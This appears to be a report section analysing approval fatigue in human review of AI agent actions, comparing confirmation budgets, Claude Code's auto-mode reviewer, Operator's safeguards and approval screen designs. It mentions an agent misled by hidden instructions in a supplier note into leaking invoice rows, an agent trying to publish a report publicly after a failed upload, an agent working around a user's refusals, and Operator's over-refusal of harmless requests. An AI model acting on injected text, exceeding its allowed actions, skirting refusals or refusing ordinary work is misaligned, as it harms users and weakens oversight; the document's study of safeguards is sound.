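Measurements of people at work support the idea that performance changes with workload, but not a steady decline of two percentage points per request. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, which means they raised more false alarms later on. A reviewer who changed in the same way would refuse more harmless requests rather than rubber-stamp them.

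Mou and colleagues also found nine people in a picture-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second half of their sessions, although all nine had passed the project's attention checks. They give the example of a radiologist whose performance declines over the morning and recovers after lunch, which a curve that only falls can't represent. Their own method therefore assumes no particular curve and sends the expert fewer cases when recent answers were wrong.

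An approval gate rarely produces that information, because nobody learns whether an approved command was harmless unless something visibly goes wrong. Planted test requests would provide it, but each one takes some of the reviewer's attention. If the reviewer can handle 25 requests a day, five test requests would use a fifth of that capacity.

The closest field evidence comes from reviews of finished code rather than permission prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between their earliest and latest reviews, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines of code. Over the same period in the same projects, approval rates for code written by people fell. The agents' pull requests also didn't get smaller, so easier reviews probably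 don't explain the rise.

A rising approval rate doesn't prove that the catch rate is falling, since reviewers may have learned which agents they could rely on. But the change built up with experience, over an average of about 29 reviews per person. If reviewers did become less careful, a night's rest may not restore their scrutiny, in which case Turan's curve would start lower each week.

### A day with 200 actions

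The effect on an ordinary working day is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day that could go to a reviewer with a capacity of 25:

- 10 are irreversible, and on average 2 of them are dangerous.
- 30 are hard to undo, and on average 0.8 of them are dangerous.
- 160 are easy to undo, and on average 0.2 of them are dangerous.

The requests arrive in random order, so a dangerous one is as likely to come late in the day as early. If the agent asks only about the 10 irreversible actions, the reviewer stays within capacity and catches both dangerous requests. If it asks about 40, the last 15 exceed the reviewer's capacity. The catch rate falls to 70% by the 40th request and averages 94% over all 40, so the reviewer catches 0.94 × 2.8 ≈ 2.6 dangerous requests. If it asks about all 200, the average drops to 37.8%, and the reviewer catches 0.378 × 3 ≈ 1.1.

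| Requests per day | Dangers among them | Average catch rate | Dangers caught | Dangers caught if a fresh reviewer catches 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 2.8 | 94% | 2.6 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 38% | 1.1 | 0.19 |

Asking about all 200 actions shows the reviewer only 0.2 more dangers, and the loss of attention outweighs that gain. The reviewer now catches only about 0.8 of the 2 irreversible dangers, because most of the requests are about the 160 easily undone actions, which are nearly harmless.

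Assuming random order may overstate how well the larger budgets work. Agents often publish, deploy or send things at the end of a job, after the reviewer has answered everything else. If all 10 irreversible requests came last, the reviewer would catch 1.6 of the 2 dangers with 40 requests and only 0.4 with 200.

The last column replaces Turan's perfect fresh reviewer with one who catches 17% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, and reduces the rest of the curve in proportion. Requesting approval for 40 actions is still the best of the three budgets, but it stops fewer than one dangerous action every two days, while about 2.5 a day get through. The best budget stops only 0.26 more dangerous actions a day than the worst, so choosing the right number of requests helps very little if people don't read them even when fresh.

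Improving what each request shows can do more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) with a conventional prompt and 29 of 120 (24.2%) with the design that gave them the most help. Most of the improvement came from adding information. That design showed the same facts as a plain chronological log, arranged differently, and its further gain over the log may have been chance. Approvals of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

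These results correspond to catch rates of 45% and about 76%. In the example with 40 requests, the better design would raise dangers caught from 1.2 to 2.0 a day. Participants in that experiment saw as many unsafe requests as legitimate ones, so real catch rates would probably be lower with either design. But the gain is three times the difference between the best and worst budgets for a reviewer who starts at 17%.

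### How much depends on the assumed curve

The ranking of the three budgets depends on how far people's attention falls. Turan's curve ends at a catch rate of 20%. If it stopped falling at 60%, asking about all 200 actions would catch as many dangers as asking about the 10 irreversible ones. Asking about all 200 would match the budget of 40 requests only if the curve stopped falling at about 86%.

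The three-week app experiment measured a decline that can replace Turan's curve. Students started with a catch rate of 89%, and each repeated warning reduced their odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%. Applied to the example, that decline gives about 1.8 dangers caught with 10 requests, 2.3 with 40 and 1.2 with 200, close to the results from Turan's curve. This is only a rough check, since the students saw fewer than five warnings a day and had nights to recover, so 200 requests in one day is far outside the range measured. But the order of the three budgets doesn't depend on Turan's choice of curve.

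### What one request costs the others

A count of dangerous actions gives a lost afternoon the same weight as a leaked password. Suppose a dangerous action costs $5,000 if it is irreversible, $500 if it is hard to undo and $50 if it is easy to undo. One in five irreversible actions is dangerous, so asking about one can prevent an expected loss of $1,000. The expected loss is about $13 for an action that is hard to undo and 6 cents for one that is easy to undo. The table assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh.

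| Requests per day | Expected loss they cover | Average catch rate | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (irreversible) | $10,000 | 100% | $10,000 |
| 25 (the same 10 and 15 that are hard to undo) | $10,200 | 100% | $10,200 |
| 40 (all 10 and all 30) | $10,400 | 94% | $9,776 |
| 200 (everything) | $10,410 | 38% | $3,935 |

With 40 requests, the reviewer catches more dangers than with 10 but prevents less loss. Asking about the 30 hard-to-undo actions prevents about $376 of loss but lowers the average catch rate to 94%, which lets through $600 of expected loss from the irreversible actions. The best of these budgets is 25 requests, which is exactly the reviewer's capacity.

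When requests arrive in random order, the average catch rate depends only on how many there are, not on which actions they concern. For any given number of requests, the reviewer therefore prevents the most loss if the agent asks about the actions with the highest expected loss, p × L. The agent should add requests in descending order of p × L and stop when another request would lower the catch rate on the others enough to let through more expected loss than it would prevent.

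That adds one term to the earlier formula for the value of asking. Let a be the loss that later requests will fail to prevent because this one used up some attention:

value of asking = p × r × L − c − a

If the reviewer has passed the capacity of 25 but not yet reached the bottom of the curve, each extra request lowers the catch rate on every later one by two percentage points. If a single irreversible request with an expected loss of $1,000 is still to come, the extra request adds $20 to that expected loss. Asking about an easily undone action isn't worthwhile even without the added $20, because it prevents at most 6 cents of loss and takes 50 cents of the user's time. Asking about an action that is hard to undo prevents $13 of loss for the same 50 cents of time, so it would be worthwhile if it didn't also add the $20.

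A request early in the day also has a cost if many more will follow, because it pushes a later one past the reviewer's capacity. In the example, adding a 26th request to the 25 in random order prevents about $13 of loss but reduces the loss the others prevent by about $8, so it is just worth sending. A 27th still prevents $13 but costs $15, and by the 40th the cost is $64.

On a day with fewer than 25 requests, a is zero and the simple formula holds. It is also zero for a reviewer whose catch rate has already fallen as far as it can, but more requests won't be useful until that reviewer takes a break.

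### Applying the rule when the day isn't known in advance

The table assumes that the agent knows all 200 actions beforehand. In practice, it has to decide whether to ask about each action as it comes up, without knowing what will follow. It can approximate the rule by asking only when the expected loss that the reviewer would prevent exceeds the interruption cost plus a margin for the reviewer's limited attention. The developer can raise this margin when requests are using up the daily budget too quickly and lower it when there are few requests. During training, FALCON similarly increases the penalty for sending cases to the expert whenever the expert's share of the work exceeds its target.

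The rule also requires estimates of p, and even careful reviewers may disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model judge his 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the cautious one considered 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers. In the budget example, though, the irreversible actions carry 75 times the expected loss of those that are hard to undo, so an estimate of p could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing which actions come first.

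Ranking requests is harder when one person supervises several agents, because the best question to answer first depends on all the questions that are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* proves that no ranking calculated for each agent separately can always choose the right one. The paper instead calculates how much two tasks delay each other when both need the same person, which it calls the pairwise price of shared attention. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the resulting policy cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible one, and 18% to 31% less than three common rules for when to ask.

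That figure measures delay. The model assumes that the user's answers are always right, so it leaves out the loss of scrutiny that Turan's curve describes. It does include agents that continue with other work while a question waits, which could also help with fatigue. If several requests are waiting, the user can answer the most dangerous first, while still fresh, so the 160 nearly harmless ones can't reduce the attention those get.

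A simpler alternative is a fixed limit on the number of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested limits of one to three questions per task on eight language models that handled customer-service requests from simulated users. Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session on average. The limits cut a measure of the users' effort by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of their unrestricted task-completion score. Also checking each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the effort by another 13%, with little loss in the score.

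Those limits covered only questions the agent chose to ask, such as which size a shopper wanted, and not confirmations required by the company's rules. Once an agent had used up its questions, it continued without asking, which is reasonable when the worst outcome is the wrong size of shirt. At an approval gate, the same behaviour would let every later action through without review, so an agent that reaches its limit before an irreversible action should wait or refuse.

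## Reserving confirmation for irreversible actions

Under the budget rule, an agent should use its limited confirmation requests on the actions with the highest expected loss. Estimating that loss for every command is difficult, so many designs instead have the agent ask only before actions that can't be undone.

The formula for the value of asking shows why this is a good approximation. Suppose an interruption costs 50 cents and the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions. If a mistake costs $50 to repair, asking is worthwhile only when the action has at least a 5.9% chance of being dangerous. If the mistake causes an irreversible loss of $5,000, a 0.06% chance is enough. A developer who knows which actions are irreversible can therefore usually decide correctly when to ask, even with only a rough idea of how often the agent errs.

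### Claude Code's tiers

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in a similar way, but it sends the risky ones to an automated reviewer instead of the user. The first of the three tiers Anthropic describes covers tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder, which need no check because developers can review them through version control, such as Git. The automated reviewer judges actions in the third tier, which covers shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file changes outside the project.

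That reviewer applies more than twenty block rules, which Anthropic divides into four groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Overwriting shared code history, deleting cloud storage in bulk, sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging, installing a permanent way into the system, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code copied from outside projects, searching for usable passwords, sending data to a service the user never named |
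| Bypassing review or affecting others | Putting code straight into the main version, updating live systems, changing jobs the agent didn't create |

Only the first group is mainly about irreversible damage. A user could reverse a change to the agent's permissions in seconds, but in the meantime the agent could use the new permissions to do something permanent. Reversibility alone therefore doesn't justify skipping confirmation.

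The rules also exempt harmless cases, such as installing software that the project already lists. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to judge what an action does rather than how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer should assess the script's contents. The reviewer also treats a chain of commands as one action.

Scripted runs have nobody to answer a question. They start in Manual mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If a script uses auto mode and the reviewer blocks too many actions, Claude Code ends the process. In an interactive session, it would go back to asking the user.

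### Operator's levels of confirmation

OpenAI relied more on the user in Operator, a web-browsing agent that it released as a research preview in January 2025. It classified tasks and actions by how severe and how reversible their potential harm was, according to its *Operator System Card* (2025). Operator declined some tasks, such as buying or selling stocks, and was supposed to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page. The user took over the browser to enter passwords and payment details, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*.

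OpenAI first ran the model without these safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 mistakes. Eight were reversible within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong food order, and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. Correcting the reminder takes seconds, but that only helps if the user notices the error before missing a dose.

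In a test of 607 tasks, Operator with its safeguards asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI reports that a later version reached 94% and asked before every financial transaction in the test. These figures measure how often the agent asked, not how well people answered. OpenAI also estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. To reach that reduction when the agent asks 92% of the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are shown. If they caught 17%, the reduction would be 16%. People probably do better with Operator's requests than with shell commands, because someone who ordered shoes can recognise the wrong pair.

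### The same action in different places

Sending code to a team's shared repository is routine, but sending it to a public one is a leak, and the two commands can look almost identical. Anthropic therefore changed auto mode to check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the action runs. Similarly, for Git commands that discard work, the reviewer now receives the project's current status, which lists any changes that the developer hasn't committed and would lose permanently.

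The same problem affects the second tier. Version control can restore only the versions of a file that someone has committed, so an agent that overwrites an hour of uncommitted work has done something irreversible inside the project folder. Editing a settings file can also affect another system that reads it immediately.

A stress test suggests that this gap matters. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the test, apparently the one by Ji and colleagues. The researchers gave Claude Code 128 prompts about four maintenance jobs, such as cleaning up branches and restarting services. They varied how specific the request was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions (81%) that the graders thought it should have blocked. The automated reviewer saw 160 of the test's 253 actions and let through 70.3% of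 those it should have blocked. These figures imply that the reviewer wrongly approved about 64 of the 115 actions and never saw the other 51.

The 81% figure isn't an estimate for ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately made many prompts ambiguous and another Claude model graded the actions, with some human checking. But a stronger reviewer would not have prevented the 51 misses that never reached it. Catching them would require checking more actions, including some that look reversible.

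### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Even a well-placed confirmation request can fail if the harm depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

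A policy of asking only about irreversible actions would stop this agent at the right moment, because nobody can recall the email. But the agent copied the rows in a reversible step without asking, and the request to send the file doesn't show that step.

The researchers tested whether a different approval screen could help. They assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four screens, 20 people each, and asked each person to judge 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps in order. The fourth, the consequence-oriented screen, contained the same facts as the third but stated their combined effect in one place, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It linked this statement to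 the steps that supported it and left the user to decide whether the action was allowed.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

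Participants also answered 81.7% of questions about the requests correctly with the consequence-oriented screen, compared with 57.1% with the short description. After statistical adjustment, the consequence-oriented screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The screen didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several files, and participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

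Decisions took about 17 seconds longer with the better screen than with the short description. That adds about three minutes a day for ten requests and almost an hour for 200. Users are much more likely to accept the extra time if the agent asks only about irreversible actions.

The researchers also tested the software that supplies these statements. It records which files the agent made from which others and compares the pending action with the user's instructions. They used it to block actions by two small language models, each in 120 runs where an attacker tried to misdirect the agent. Blocking cut unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. The models completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, down from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106, out of 120 each.

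Most of this protection depended on the record of earlier steps. The full software detected 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of those steps. It detected 51 when some of the agent's activity was missing from the log. With that incomplete log, blocking every action the software couldn't judge reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. The runs repeated 24 attack templates five times each, so they give less information than 120 different attacks would.

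### Disagreement and rare requests

Someone still has to decide which actions count as irreversible or risky. Turan used a language model to simulate a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one concerned with strict compliance. Their overall agreement was 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious and compliance reviewers agreed fairly well (0.71), but the cautious and pragmatic ones agreed less (0.42). The reviewers disagreed mainly about how much risk to tolerate.

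Real developers could disagree in the same way. Updating a test copy of a website is easy to reverse, but one team may use that copy only for experiments while another shows it to customers. Asking whether an action is reversible narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because the answer also depends on how much time and money people think a repair might take.

Reserving confirmation for irreversible actions also makes it harder for an attacker to tire the user. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action among harmless ones. If the agent requests confirmation for 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. If it requests confirmation for 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. This result depends on the same assumed fatigue curve as his other figures.

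If nearly all irreversible actions are harmless, approving them will still become routine, only more slowly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* warns that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, but it couldn't test this because its requests were evenly split between safe and unsafe. Fewer requests reduce fatigue, but they also leave the user less familiar with the work they must judge. A user who hears from an agent once in three hours has to work out what it has been doing, so each request has to include more background.

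### Undo in place of asking

Developers can also make more actions reversible. A system can save a snapshot of the user's files before the agent starts, or hold deleted files for a month before erasing them. It can also let the agent prepare a change without applying it, for example by drafting an email but not sending it.

These measures can protect users better than a confirmation request. The earlier action, with a 0.2% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, has an expected loss of $10. A reviewer who catches 17% of dangerous requests reduces this to $8.30, and the $0.50 cost of the interruption brings the total to $8.80. If the system instead runs the action and keeps a copy, anyone who notices a mistake in time can repair it for $50. If the user notices half of the mistakes in time, the expected loss is about $5.05, with no interruption. Undo is the better choice if the user notices more than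 about 12% of mistakes in time.

Obvious damage, such as a missing folder, is easy to notice in time to undo it. Even a delay of a few seconds before an approved action runs could help, as the chance to reverse an answer did in visual search. Less visible mistakes, such as a wrong medication date, are harder to catch because nobody may look until the saved copy has expired.

A related method is to run the agent in a disposable environment. OpenAI advises developers who build computer-using agents to run local experiments in a container, an isolated environment whose files disappear when it stops. It also advises them to keep personal files and passwords out of the container, and to limit which websites the agent can reach for tasks that need the internet. The agent can then delete everything in its environment without harming anyone, so there is little reason for it to ask about each command.

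Snapshots need protection from the agent, since an agent with permission to delete any file can delete the backups too. Neither snapshots nor containers can take back information that has left the system. The user can change a leaked password, but can't undo the disclosure of a customer's medical record. Confirmation requests are therefore most useful for actions that send something out, such as publishing, paying and messaging.

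### Refusing outright and approving plans

Some actions are so dangerous that a system shouldn't offer them for approval at all. Auto mode's reviewer should never approve actions classed as "hard denies", such as sending code or secrets to outsiders, whatever the user has said. A user who wants such an action must run it personally or leave auto mode. This avoids the reviewer's usual mistake of treating a vague request as permission.

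Strict refusal also blocks legitimate work. In the prescribing trial, it delayed treatment for four patients. OpenAI tuned an early version of Operator to be especially cautious, and it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks in an artificial test set. But it also wrongly refused 45% of the harmless requests in a standard conversational test, compared with 10% for the general model GPT-4o. Outright refusal therefore suits narrow categories in which almost no request is legitimate.

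Users who approve a whole plan make one decision instead of many, and they make it before the agent has done anything. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, so they do seem to consider the plans. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar for finished work, where the agent completes a logical unit and then shows all the changes together. This works for edits that the user can still reject, but an email would already have been sent.

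An agent may discover halfway through an approved plan that its approach doesn't work and try something the user never considered. Plan approval protects an irreversible step only if the software compares the actual step with what the user approved, including the recipient and the files, and stops if they differ. Refusals also need a clear scope. After an interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The paper proposes letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out every approach that needs the same access.

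### Replacing tired reviewers or repairing their role

Anthropic argues for replacing human review because auto mode caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than the testers did. The gap existed even early in the testers' sessions, so asking people less often wouldn't close it. An automated reviewer also doesn't get bored, and it can check every command more cheaply than any person could. In one example from the work of Anthropic's own staff, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. A developer who had been approving commands all afternoon might well have missed it.

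Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers have created conditions in which people fail. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described the "irony of automation", that the more a machine does, the less its operators practise the skills they need when it goes wrong. Handing routine review to a model would make this worse, because the user would still have to judge the rare, difficult cases, with less practice.

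The proposed remedies extend beyond better dialog boxes to how organisations train and manage reviewers. Organisations would train reviewers to recognise typical errors and have them regularly do the underlying task without AI. Reviewers would work in shifts, rotate between tasks, and sometimes record their own judgement before seeing the agent's proposal. Nobody would review an action they stood to benefit from approving, and managers would drop productivity targets that reward speed. Organisations would also plant errors to detect when a reviewer needed a break or more training.

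On this view, Anthropic's experiment measured people in the conditions that Mitchell and colleagues want to change. The students in the app-store experiment and the volunteers with the consequence-oriented screen did much better when judging requests was a main part of their task. However, neither group had to find one bad request among hundreds.

The evidence for the full programme is much thinner. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and ran no trial. They draw on research into automation and decision-making in other settings, and present a few of the measures as new. They also acknowledge drawbacks: tracking how carefully reviewers work is a form of workplace surveillance, and users may dislike designs that make them think harder. Rotating reviewers is also impossible for a developer working alone.

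Separate reviewers would also know less about what the user wanted, so they could easily misjudge what the user had agreed to, as auto mode does. Showing them the user's exact instructions, as the consequence-oriented screen does, would help only when those instructions cover the case.

Anthropic's case rests mostly on its own figures, and the stress test shows how much the automated reviewer's performance depends on the cases it is given. Anthropic still wants people to review high-stakes changes. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies and want to reserve human attention for decisions that need it. Both sides accept some division of work between people and automated checks, and they differ mainly over how much to invest in the human reviewer.

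The time that review takes makes it hard to avoid dividing the work between people and software. At 33 seconds per decision, a separate reviewer would need about 1.8 hours a day for 200 requests but less than six minutes for the ten irreversible ones. One suggestion, from the work that introduced the consequence-oriented screen, is to send people the cases that the software can't judge, along with a statement of what evidence is missing.

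A direct test would give the same planted commands to auto mode and to trained reviewers who have no other task, see each command's consequences and work in short shifts. It would need to keep dangerous commands rare and count refusals of harmless ones. No published experiment appears to have made this comparison.
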